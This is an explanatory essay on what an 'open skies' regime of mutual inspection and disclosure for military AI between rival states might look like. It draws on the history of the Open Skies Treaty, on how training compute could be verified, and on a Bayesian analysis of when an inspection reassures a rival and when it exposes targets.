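# Open Skies for AI: mutual inspection and disclosure between states over military artificial intelligence

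## What an open skies regime for AI would be

An open skies regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement under which rival states see enough of each other's military AI to correct false fears and to notice real preparations in time. Military rivals have to judge each other's strength from incomplete information, and AI makes this harder. Each may fear that the other is secretly building an AI system that would decide a war, for example one that could shut down a country's power and communications, or locate the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. Because neither can tell whether the fear is justified, each may speed up its own program or try to wreck the other's before it succeeds.

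Both reactions have precedents. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recalls. The paper argues that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them, and it expects some leaders to consider attacking data centers in the same way. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a less dramatic form of racing, in which armed forces cut testing short because they expect the other side to field a system first, and so cause the rush they feared. Similar pressure may have rushed poison gas into use in the First World War. The CNAS paper called talk of an "AI arms race" overblown, but this pressure can do damage even without a full race.

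Military strength is hard to judge partly because more of it now depends on software. A rival can count aircraft, but two identical aircraft may perform very differently depending on their code. CNAS warned that this shift could worsen leaders' estimates of relative strength, though it said estimates could also improve because AI helps intelligence services analyze what they collect. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws on the nuclear case, in which American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, because the consequences of being wrong were too large to ignore.

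Inspection and disclosure help only if rivals would hold back, or at least be less alarmed, once they knew what the other was doing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it is confident that the other is restrained too. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more guarded, arguing that a state has little reason to take part if it is ahead and believes its lead in AI will be lasting and decisive, because warning its rival would give up part of that advantage.

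### The treaty and the analogy

The Treaty on Open Skies grew out of a proposal that President Eisenhower made to the Soviet Union in 1955. The proposal didn't lead to an agreement at the time, but George H. W. Bush later revived it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NATO members and successor states of the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in 1992, and it entered into force in 2002. It let the parties fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over each other's territory, under quotas. Both the United States and Russia have since left it. The treaty didn't limit any weapons, and its preamble refers to "greater openness and transparency" in military activities, according to the State Department's copy of the text, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Open Skies Treaty*.

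Under an open skies regime for AI, rivals would agree to show each other some defined part of their military AI effort, such as where the large data centers are or when a large training run is about to begin. Aircraft might play a minor part, since a photograph of a data center shows a roof, cooling equipment and a power line, whereas one of a tank regiment shows most of what a general wants to know about it. The structure of the bargain carries over better. Each side consents to being observed, gets the same access it gives, and knows in advance what the instruments can pick up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) offers the treaty's rule allowing only certified sensors with a predetermined resolution as a model for limiting what inspectors learn inside a data center. The Fulcrum reports that some defenders of the treaty also argue that letting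 a rival look reassures in a way that satellite pictures taken without permission cannot.

An open skies regime for AI is an analogy. No treaty establishes one, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no full draft under the name "Open Skies for AI". The closest published use is a short passage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which says that mutual observation of AI projects "echoes the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty". Observation there has the narrow purpose of helping states that threaten to sabotage each other's dangerous projects tell those projects from data centers that only serve consumers. The passage does not specify who would inspect what, or on what terms.

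Related proposals cover pieces of the ground:

- Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an existing agreement of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and argues that states should derive similar confidence-building measures for military AI.
- An article in Lawfare proposes that states exchange data on military AI models, including the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.
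- *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secret projects, such as a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines, as groundwork for later monitoring.
- AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of how governments might handle the technology, goes furthest and makes all AI research public.

Diplomacy is still well short of any of these arrangements. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their presidents later agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither agreement gives either state a right to inspect the other's military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China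 can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two governments should exchange technical good practice and avoid anything resembling an arms control deal. The White House accord of September 2026 covers safety controls and outside audits of AI models but does not regulate autonomous weapons, as Mahmood (2026) notes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*.

### Military AI and how it is made

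*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. The definition is based on who uses the system because the technology is general-purpose; CNAS compares it to the internal combustion engine. In intelligence analysis, AI sorts through images, video and intercepted messages. Decision-support programs summarize a situation or propose a plan. The Belfer Center traces their American use back to DART, a tool from the late 1980s that planned the transport of troops and supplies. Targeting systems identify and rank targets. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision, and in cyber operations AI finds and exploits flaws in a rival's computers. One model can serve several of these purposes, as well as civilian ones.

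Developers train the most capable AI models in data centers, which house AI chips, often many thousands of them, and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. An AI chip is a processor specialized for AI work, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). During a training run, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference.

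Compute is the capacity for all this work, and people count it either in chips or in operations performed. The two are easy to confuse, so take an imaginary case. A defense ministry runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed and in practice manages 40 percent of that. The run then takes

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

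Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days, so an inspector who counts the chips cannot tell how large the run was without also knowing how long and how hard they ran.

Weights differ from everything else in this list because they are a file. Producing them may take months and a building full of hardware, but copying them requires neither, and a copy can run on far fewer chips somewhere else. Timing therefore matters a great deal to Daley, who notes that a regime that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

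### Announcing, talking, checking and capping

*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, observes that writers on the subject use "transparency" in several senses. They also often confuse it with three related ideas. The example of the imaginary training run shows how the four differ.

If the ministry tells its rival beforehand that the run will take place and roughly how large it will be, that is a *transparency measure*. The rival has only the ministry's word that the information is true.

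Now suppose that the rival's satellites pick up new construction at the site and its officials call a hotline to ask about it. The hotline is a *confidence-building measure*, a usually voluntary step meant to reduce suspicion and accidental escalation. This category overlaps with transparency, since CNAS counts transparency, notification and monitoring among the usual means of building confidence. "Transparency" refers to what a state reveals and "confidence-building" to its reason for revealing it, and both terms apply to Open Skies.

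*Verification* is the rival's check on a declaration or commitment. Instruments or inspectors establish, for example, whether the run really used 50,000 chips for 90 days. Panda distinguishes two traditions that AI writers tend to conflate. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks inside states that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In arms control verification, states check each other under an agreed protocol, as they would in an open skies regime.

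*Arms limitation* restricts the activity itself. If the two states had agreed to ban runs above 10^26 operations, the ministry's run would be a violation even if the ministry had announced it openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits of this type, under a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips and check their use.

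States need not adopt these measures in order. They can cap something without being able to check it, although *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that such a treaty would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They can also check without capping, as in Daley's test case, where the United States and China must each declare any run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Only undeclared or unmonitored runs are forbidden, so development continues, but each side gains warning. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap but still a useful one. Of the arrangements now under discussion, it is the closest to what Open Skies did for armies.

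### What there is to observe

An observer might want to see the physical infrastructure, the computation that runs on it, or the software that armed forces use. Each is harder to observe than the one before.

Infrastructure is the easiest part to observe because it is large. A cluster of thousands of chips draws a great deal of power, needs cooling, and depends on a supply chain with few producers. Sources disagree about how much of it a determined state could hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* asserts that satellite imagery easily reveals undeclared data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that aerial and satellite images, including infrared ones, can help, especially together with inspections of suspect sites, but that these methods would work poorly against a data center that is underwater or otherwise well hidden and tightly guarded. The second view seems right,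 because the first paper makes its claim in a passage about chip smuggling, and a government hiding a military site can spend far more on concealment than a smuggler can.

Computation leaves fewer traces outside the building. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same cluster of GPUs can train medical models and cyberweapons. Counting chips limits how much computation could have taken place (the 50,000 in the example cannot exceed about 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days), but it doesn't show how much did or for what purpose. To learn more, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the training workload consists of. Daley points out that the answers would also show how fast a state can mobilize its compute and which sites do national security work,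 so the host has reason to refuse even when it is complying.

Software in use is the hardest to inspect. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors used neutron signatures to tell apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. No comparable measurement shows what harm an AI system might do. Researchers trying to infer a model's behavior from its internal workings have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Missile inspectors could also monitor what left a factory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. AI software has no equivalent exit to watch, because a model can leave a data center over a network cable.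 A drone may also run different software the day after an inspector examines it.

The ordering depends on both sides knowing about the site. Checking the workload of a declared data center, with the host's cooperation, may well be easier than finding a hidden one. The line between computation and use is also not fixed. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities when they spend more computation on reasoning during use, without a new training run, and an agreement that covers only training would miss that gain.

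## How the Open Skies Treaty worked and how it lost the United States and Russia

Eisenhower made his offer at a summit in Geneva in 1955. He thought states should first inspect each other's military establishments, as a step toward limiting arms, so that there could be "no frightful surprises" (speech quoted in Frank 2020, *An Open Question*). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused because he expected the Americans to use the flights for spying. He had some grounds for this. According to *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block 1999), a history from the US Defense Department, Eisenhower had approved a high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, in 1954. It first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956, and the United States flew 23 more missions before Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

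Satellites then took over the work, and Clear and Block judge that by the late 1960s they did it better than aircraft. George H. W. Bush therefore already had satellite pictures when he revived the idea in May 1989. He wanted to test whether Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness was genuine, and to regain the initiative after a run of Soviet arms control proposals. On Canadian advice he widened the plan from two countries to all of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Frank mentions a more practical motive that arose during the talks. The treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which the two alliances signed in November 1990, included no aerial inspection, and just before signing it the Soviet Union moved or reassigned huge numbers of troops and weapons so that inspectors couldn't check them.

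The talks took four conferences over two years. NATO wanted cameras that could pick out details 15 centimeters across, while the Soviet side would go no finer than 30. Moscow wanted every party to receive the images, and Washington objected that this would help everyone improve their camouflage. Moscow also wanted the host country to have the right to insist that its own aircraft be used. The Soviet position prevailed on all three points, but Moscow agreed to open its entire territory and to allow radar, which it had at first resisted.

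Ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, but it could not enter into force until every state with a large flight quota had ratified it. Russia and Belarus took nine years to do so. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* dates the last necessary ratification to 2 November 2001 and entry into force to 1 January 2002. In the meantime, the parties practiced with joint trial flights, and the United States had taken part in more than 30 by 1999.

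### One flight, step by step

Suppose an American crew plans to land at Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, at 9 a.m. on a Thursday. The *Treaty on Open Skies* sets a time limit for almost every step that follows.

The United States must notify Russia by 9 a.m. on Monday, 72 hours ahead, and must tell all the other parties at the same time. The notice lists the crew members and their passport numbers, identifies the aircraft and gives the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice, and if it wants to supply the aircraft itself, it must say so in its reply.

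When the plane lands, officials of both countries check that the sensors are still covered. The covers open only from outside the aircraft, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way in. Up to ten Russian inspectors then have eight hours to inspect the plane with X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and a borescope, a thin probe for looking into closed spaces. They compare the cameras with the certified ones and search for hidden equipment that the treaty forbids, such as a receiver for intercepting radio signals. They must finish at least four hours before the observation flight. Russia can also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over test targets on the ground. If it does, the Americans may extend their stay by a day.

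The Americans hand over their mission plan, with the route and altitudes, only after they arrive. If they do this at noon on Thursday, Russia has until 4 p.m. to accept it or propose changes. If the two sides still disagree at 8 p.m., the Americans may cancel the mission without it counting against their quota. The flight cannot begin before noon on Friday. By then, Russia has known for four days that a plane was coming but has known its route for only one. One day is too little time to move a tank division, but it is enough to cover something small with a tarpaulin or, in the case of AI, to replace a piece of software.

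Two Russian flight monitors and an interpreter join the crew, plus one more monitor for each sensor operator's station. They may walk around the cabin, enter the flight deck, listen to the radio and compare the plane's course with the plan, as long as they don't interfere with the crew. The plane may not circle over a single point, and nobody may transmit images from it. The flight must end within 96 hours of the scheduled arrival, so this one must end by 9 a.m. the following Monday. Clear and Block explain that missions over the largest countries may need two or more days of flying with fuel stops, and that a crew can also use spare days to wait for better weather. After the flight, the Americans have 24 hours to leave.

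The treaty was written with film in mind, and its rules for film are as careful as those for the aircraft. The crew seals each roll in a container in front of both sides. A Russian laboratory has three days to develop the film after the plane reaches the airport from which it will leave the country. If the Americans take the film home, they have ten days from their departure to develop it, and two Russian officials may come along to watch the processing and collect a copy. Within seven days of leaving, the Americans must also send every party a report on the flight, and any party can then order copies of the pictures.

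### What each rule was for

The host cannot close any area to observation. A mission plan may include any point in the country, even airspace that the host has marked as hazardous. The host can ask for changes only because of weather, the condition of an airfield or a conflict with the treaty's rules, and every point must remain observable after those changes. Clear and Block note that hosts cannot restrict flights on grounds of national security, and that foreign crews could fly over even the White House. If hosts could exempt sensitive sites, they would exempt the places their rivals most wanted to see. The treaty's one restriction on where planes may fly that is unrelated to safety is that they must stay at least ten kilometers from the border of any state outside the treaty. This rule later caused a great deal of trouble.

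The treaty uses quotas to keep each state's right to observe others in proportion to its duty to accept observation. A state's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept each year. Its active quota, the number it may conduct, cannot be higher. The passive quota is 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Germany, France and the United Kingdom have 12 each, and Portugal has 2. Any two states are also meant to have equal rights over each other, but the first distribution gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus and gave them only four over the United States. The overall distribution was more balanced. Russia and Belarus could make 26 flights, all over NATO members, and other states could make 28 over Russia and Belarus.

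The host may supply the aircraft, an arrangement diplomats called the "taxi option", because a visiting plane might carry something that inspectors miss. But a host could then offer a plane with poor cameras, so the treaty requires its plane to carry the full set of sensors at the highest performance allowed, with looser requirements in the first years. The visitors may inspect those sensors before takeoff and direct or personally operate them during the flight.

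Every sensor must be of a kind that all parties can buy commercially, so no state can use technology the others cannot obtain or examine. Before an aircraft type flies its first mission, the other parties may send up to 40 experts, at most four from each country, to certify it. They examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods and then watch the sensors operate in flight. The type cannot fly missions until they all agree on the certification report.

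The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) said that sharing the images leaves "no monopoly on information". A state can't easily exaggerate what it found when the accused state and all the neighbors have the same images. The Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, where each party has a representative, deals with new sensors, the yearly division of flights and complaints about compliance. It decides by consensus, so any single state can block a decision, and Frank points out that nothing in the system works like a court.

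### Why the limit was 30 centimeters

The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), an official copy from one of the treaty's two depositaries, defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects at which they still appear separate. One can picture the ground as a grid of squares that wide, with no detail visible inside any square. The table shows how many squares a tank covers at each of the treaty's resolution limits, assuming a hull about 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide.

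| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Squares covered by the tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 cm | about 23 by 12 |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 cm | 14 by 7 |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | about 2 by 1 |

At a resolution of 30 centimeters, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck and count the tanks in a row. A hatch handle, a sensor window or the lettering on the hull disappears inside a single square of the image, as does nearly everything that would help an engineer copy the tank or find its weak spots. Clear and Block note that the sample photographs they print at this resolution show an aircraft's type but not its exact make or model, even after enhancement. NATO's preferred limit of 15 centimeters would have divided every object into four times as many squares.

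The other sensors can record what cameras miss. An infrared scanner records heat, which can show whether an engine has been running. Radar works at night and through cloud, but shows a tank only as an indistinct shape. States made little use of either. Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that in 2021, almost thirty years after the signing, only photographic and video cameras were in operation.

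The parties enforce the camera limit through altitude, because the same camera resolves finer detail when the plane flies lower. Both sides can check a camera's resolution during certification, when the aircraft flies over a target painted on the ground with black and white bars of decreasing width. Experts from several countries find the narrowest bar they can distinguish on the film and use it to calculate the minimum height at which each camera may operate. Every mission plan must respect that minimum.

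### What the flights achieved

The parties had flown 1,000 missions by September 2013 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Open Skies Hits Milestone*) and more than 1,500 by 2020 (Davis, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*). Frank counts 1,194 between 2007 and 2019, about 92 a year. Graef reports that almost a third of all flights went over Russia and Belarus. Russia and Belarus sent more than 87 percent of their own flights over Europe and Canada, and only a small share over the United States.

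States without spy satellites gained the most. Clear and Block recall that the smaller countries had known for decades that the superpowers were photographing them from space, and could not stop it or do the same. The treaty gave them access to images of their own. A country without a suitable plane could lease one or join another state's mission. In February 2020, for example, Estonia and Lithuania took part in an American flight over Kaliningrad, the heavily armed Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) notes that a country could also order images from other states' flights for the cost of the copies.

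The best evidence that the treaty could help in a crisis comes from Ukraine. In the 17 months after fighting began over Crimea and the Donbas, states made more than a dozen flights over Ukraine and Russia. Some were "extraordinary" flights, which the states concerned arrange outside the treaty's quotas. Russian officials cited the flights as proof of their openness and published images from one of them. Frank concedes that the events of that period remain in dispute. The images gave diplomats something to discuss, but they didn't settle who was doing what in eastern Ukraine or stop the war.

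### How it came apart

The quarrels began with the ten-kilometer rule. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Since neither belonged to the treaty, Russia announced in 2010 that foreign planes had to stay ten kilometers from its borders with them. The United States and other parties regarded both regions as part of Georgia, a treaty member, and rejected the argument. Georgia has refused all Russian flights since 2012. Russia and Georgia could each cite a legal reason, and accepting the other's would have meant giving way on who owned the territory. The treaty's commission could not decide that question because it works by consensus.

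Russia next restricted flights over Kaliningrad. In 2014 it limited them to 500 kilometers, complaining that a Polish crew had zigzagged across the territory and endangered civil aviation. A single flight of that length cannot cover all of Kaliningrad, as Frank explains, so in practice the limit hid part of the territory, while Russia could still present it as a safety measure. In 2017 the United States responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii, home of the US Pacific Fleet, to 900 kilometers and withdrawing overnight accommodation at two air bases that Russian crews had used. Russia then reduced the number of its airfields open to American crews.

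The move from film to digital cameras caused a separate dispute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that a Russian An-30 received certification for digital equipment in 2014. American critics feared that digital cameras would let Russia collect information that endangered US security. In 2018 the United States refused to certify a new Russian sensor, then reversed its decision. The fear seems exaggerated, since the 30-centimeter limit applies to digital images as well as film, and American inspectors could examine the camera before any flight.

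In the same year the parties failed to agree on how to distribute the flights, and no regular missions took place. Davis attributes this to the Georgian dispute, while Frank counts the sensor quarrel among the causes. When the parties cannot agree, the treaty keeps the previous year's distribution in place for the state concerned, but this rule did not keep the missions going. Missions resumed in 2019, and Russia soon refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a military exercise. Russia cited flight safety and said the Americans had turned down another date.

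Later speeches overstated how clear it was that all this broke the treaty. According to Davis, the State Department expressed serious concern about Russia in its yearly compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 but did not find it "in violation". That finding first appeared in 2018, in the first report drafted entirely under the Trump administration. No other party thought Russia's conduct was enough to endanger the treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also accused Russia of using the flights to choose infrastructure targets for precision weapons. His officials admitted that photographing infrastructure was legal under the treaty and gave no examples.

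The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it would withdraw. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 22 November, after the presidential election but before a new president could take office. Twelve European governments said they regretted the decision and would continue to implement the treaty, although they shared American concerns about Russia.

The treaty's rule on sharing images had treated the United States and Russia alike while both were members, but it became a problem after the United States left. Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. A group of retired European commanders and ministers had warned of this imbalance. Russia, for its part, suspected that NATO members would pass their images of its territory to the United States. It demanded that the remaining parties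 promise in writing not to do so and not to close off American bases on their soil. In December 2020 it gave them until 1 January to accept these terms in legally binding form. Graef reports that 16 European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking in Vienna, and in mid-January Russia announced that it would start to withdraw.

Joe Biden, who had condemned Trump's decision as a candidate, might still have brought the United States back. But the ordinary route required the support of two thirds of the Senate, which he had no prospect of getting. In a March 2021 memo, the State Department argued that rejoining a treaty that Russia was violating would send the "wrong message", and on 27 May the United States told Russia that it would stay out. On 7 June, Vladimir Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia from the treaty (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open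 Skies Treaty*). The Russian government explained its withdrawal by saying that the American exit had "seriously upset the balance of interests" (Rammer, 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). Russia ceased to be a party on 18 December 2021.

The treaty still exists. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 parties, and *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (Karimkhanov, 2025) reports that they held a review conference in October 2025. But NATO members do not fly over each other, and Canada, for example, had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus. Belarus remains a party but does not fly. In remarks on the official website Belarus.by, one of its diplomats asked how it could exercise its rights while its neighbors kept their airspace closed to it.

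### The argument over satellites

Critics had long called the flights obsolete because military and commercial satellites often take pictures at least as good as those the treaty allows, and they don't need permission. The expense was also hard for the United States to justify on intelligence grounds. The Air Force had spent about $62 million in the 1990s converting three old weather planes, and before the withdrawal it had money set aside for two new ones. If Pompeo was right about targeting, Russia was getting useful photographs of American infrastructure in exchange for images that Washington mostly already had.

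Defenders reply that satellites follow fixed orbits, so a state can work out when one will pass overhead, and that cloud blocks their cameras, whereas a plane can fly underneath it. The point about cloud is sound, but the one about orbits is weaker, because a state also gets four days' notice of a plane and a day's notice of its route.

A stronger argument for the flights is that they produce pictures more governments can use. Most of the parties have few satellites or none. Even a government with excellent satellites may prefer not to reveal their capabilities, and others have to take its word that an image is genuine. An Open Skies photograph comes from a camera that other parties could certify, and from film that the observed state's own officials could follow from the aircraft to the laboratory. Russia would therefore have found it hard to call a photograph fake, even if it objected to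 what the photograph implied. The Wilson Quarterly calls such images tamper-proof, and says this matters more now that anyone can manipulate a digital picture.

Supporters also valued the contact between officers who flew and ate together for days at a time. The US Congress appears to have agreed, since it ordered the incoming Biden administration to explain how it would replace the military contacts as well as the lost intelligence. The effect of these contacts is hard to measure. They continued while the disputes over Georgia, Kaliningrad and Hawaii grew worse.

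The United States and Russia joined the treaty mainly for political reasons, to show good will and to reassure allies and neighbors. Both already had better pictures from satellites when they signed in 1992, and both stayed for years after the treaty entered into force, so satellites alone cannot explain why they left. Neither government expected to lose much intelligence without the flights, which probably made it easier to leave once that good will was gone. The states that did lose their view of Russia had no way to keep either country in the treaty.

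## When openness reassures a rival and when it does harm

The case for letting a rival look in depends on three steps, any of which can fail. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing plans for the worst. Credible information reduces its exaggerated fears. It then arms less, or at least stops preparing to strike.

Iraq before the 2003 war shows how uncertainty leads states to plan for the worst. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programs were running, despite having almost no direct evidence. Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well that parts of it came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Analysts therefore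 expected to find little even if the programs existed, so finding nothing could not persuade them that the programs had stopped.

Ignorance can also make a government complacent. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek built for much less than American developers were spending. When DeepSeek released it in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks governments might overlook even the approach of superintelligence, or prefer to pretend it wasn't happening. Openness would correct that mistake too, but it would leave a complacent government more frightened than before.

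Observers also have to be able to interpret the information. Arnold imagines American analysts who correctly see that China is stockpiling advanced chips but wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

Hawks dispute that changing what a state believes about its rival's weapons will change how it behaves. After the First World War the Allies supervised German disarmament closely, and Coe and Vaynman find that both the British and the French thought the supervision worked, but the settlement still failed. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the Allies knew of Germany's violations and lacked the will to act on them. They conclude more broadly that arms races come from political conflict and that Washington and Beijing want incompatible world orders,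 which inspection won't change. That is a good argument against expecting openness to end the rivalry, but a weaker one against openness itself, because two governments can have a real quarrel and still be wrong about each other's weapons, as the United States was about Iraq's.

### How good an inspection has to be

Take a state that puts the chance of secret preparation by its rival at 30 percent and will mobilize if the chance is above 20 percent. As things stand, it mobilizes. The rival now offers an inspection. If the rival is preparing, the inspection catches it 80 percent of the time, and if it is innocent, the inspection raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time. Suppose the result is clean. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is preparing anyway is

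(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 9 percent,

and the state stands down. With an inspection that catches only 30 percent of preparations, the same sum gives 0.21 ÷ 0.84, or 25 percent. The state is a little less worried and mobilizes all the same.

The difference is easier to see over 100 such cases, in 30 of which the rival really is preparing.

| Out of 100 cases | Inspection catches 80% | Inspection catches 30% |
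| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing and caught | 24 | 9 |
| Preparing and missed | 6 | 21 |
| Innocent, false alarm | 7 | 7 |
| Innocent, clean result | 63 | 63 |
| Needless mobilizations | 7 | 70 |

Without any inspection, the state would mobilize needlessly 70 times. The good inspection cuts that to 7, but 6 preparations go undetected. The poor inspection doesn't change what the state does, even though the host has let foreigners into its facilities and revealed whatever secrets they learned there. With these figures, an inspection has to catch 47.5 percent of all preparations before a clean result changes the state's decision.

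This limits how much inspection can reassure a rival about anything hard to observe, and repeating the inspection helps less than one might hope. Three clean results in a row from the poor inspection would lower the 30 percent to about 17 percent, but only if each visit had an independent chance of detecting a violation. If the rival's secret is software that inspectors don't know how to recognize, the third visit will miss it for the same reason as the first. Three visits to an innocent state will also produce at least one false alarm 27 percent of the time. Good access to data centers could therefore calm fears about a hidden build-up of chips but do little to calm fears about what the models can do.

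The mobilization threshold matters as much as the quality of the inspection. If being caught unprepared would be five times as bad as mobilizing, a state will mobilize when it puts the chance that its rival is preparing above 20 percent. If it believes that a rival's lead in AI would be decisive, being caught unprepared might be fifty times as bad, and the threshold falls to 2 percent. The inspection that catches 80 percent of preparations then no longer reassures the state, which would need one that catches about 96 percent. People who think AI will decide the next war tend to want inspection most, but they are also the hardest to reassure with it.

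Openness also doesn't reassure a rival that was calm to begin with. If the rival's initial suspicion is only 15 percent, it wouldn't mobilize without an inspection. With the good inspection, it will mobilize in about 20 cases out of 100, of which 12 are justified and 8 or 9 are false alarms. The inspection may still benefit the rival by warning it of real danger, but it creates tension where there was none.

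### When the truth is alarming

These calculations treat an alarm as a technical event, but the alarm may be correct about the inspected state. If a country is far ahead, or is training models to cripple its rival's power grid, openness confirms the rival's fears. Coe and Vaynman argue that this need not wreck an agreement that limits arms, because a state that is sure to catch cheating doesn't need to trust the other side's intentions. An open skies regime without limits is less reassuring, because the rival learns that it is behind and the agreement doesn't oblige the leader to slow down.

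Weakness can be as awkward to reveal as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its forces partly because it would have shown how weak they were. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and an inspector's report might have convinced the French that the promise was worthless.

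A third danger is that openness helps an enemy choose targets. For data centers, this worry was mostly theoretical until early March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, describes the strikes as a deliberate attempt to sow doubt about the Emirates' AI plans, though he thinks it failed. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response, and notes that data centers had long faced cyberattacks but that physical attacks on them were new. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September.

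Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that the United States and China are better protected than the Gulf states because most of their data centers lie inside their own borders. But neither country is safe, and experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) warned that American sites could be vulnerable to physical or cyber attack and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose in wartime.

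A rival can usually find a large commercial data center on its own, so declaring the address reveals little. Inspection could reveal much more. An inspector who checks chips, power and network links in good faith may learn most of what an attacker would want to know: which of twenty similar buildings trains the military's models, which electrical substation it depends on, and how long the work would stop if that substation burned.

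### Why access that assures may also expose

This conflict is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory of why rivals so seldom agree to limit arms when both would save money by doing so. They argue that a state could always dispel its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting the rival look everywhere, but refuses because of everything else the rival would see. They therefore consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete.

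Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. The first gets a reward for not arming, such as a better settlement of a dispute, and loses it if the deal collapses. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state will not cheat in secret as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a round that has not succeeded. S is the most that the state can lose if the deal ends, G is what it gains from success, and k is the cost of a round. The left side is the expected penalty for arming, and the right side is the temptation to arm. The deal ends if the arming works and the new weapon becomes obvious, or if it doesn't work and monitoring catches the attempt.

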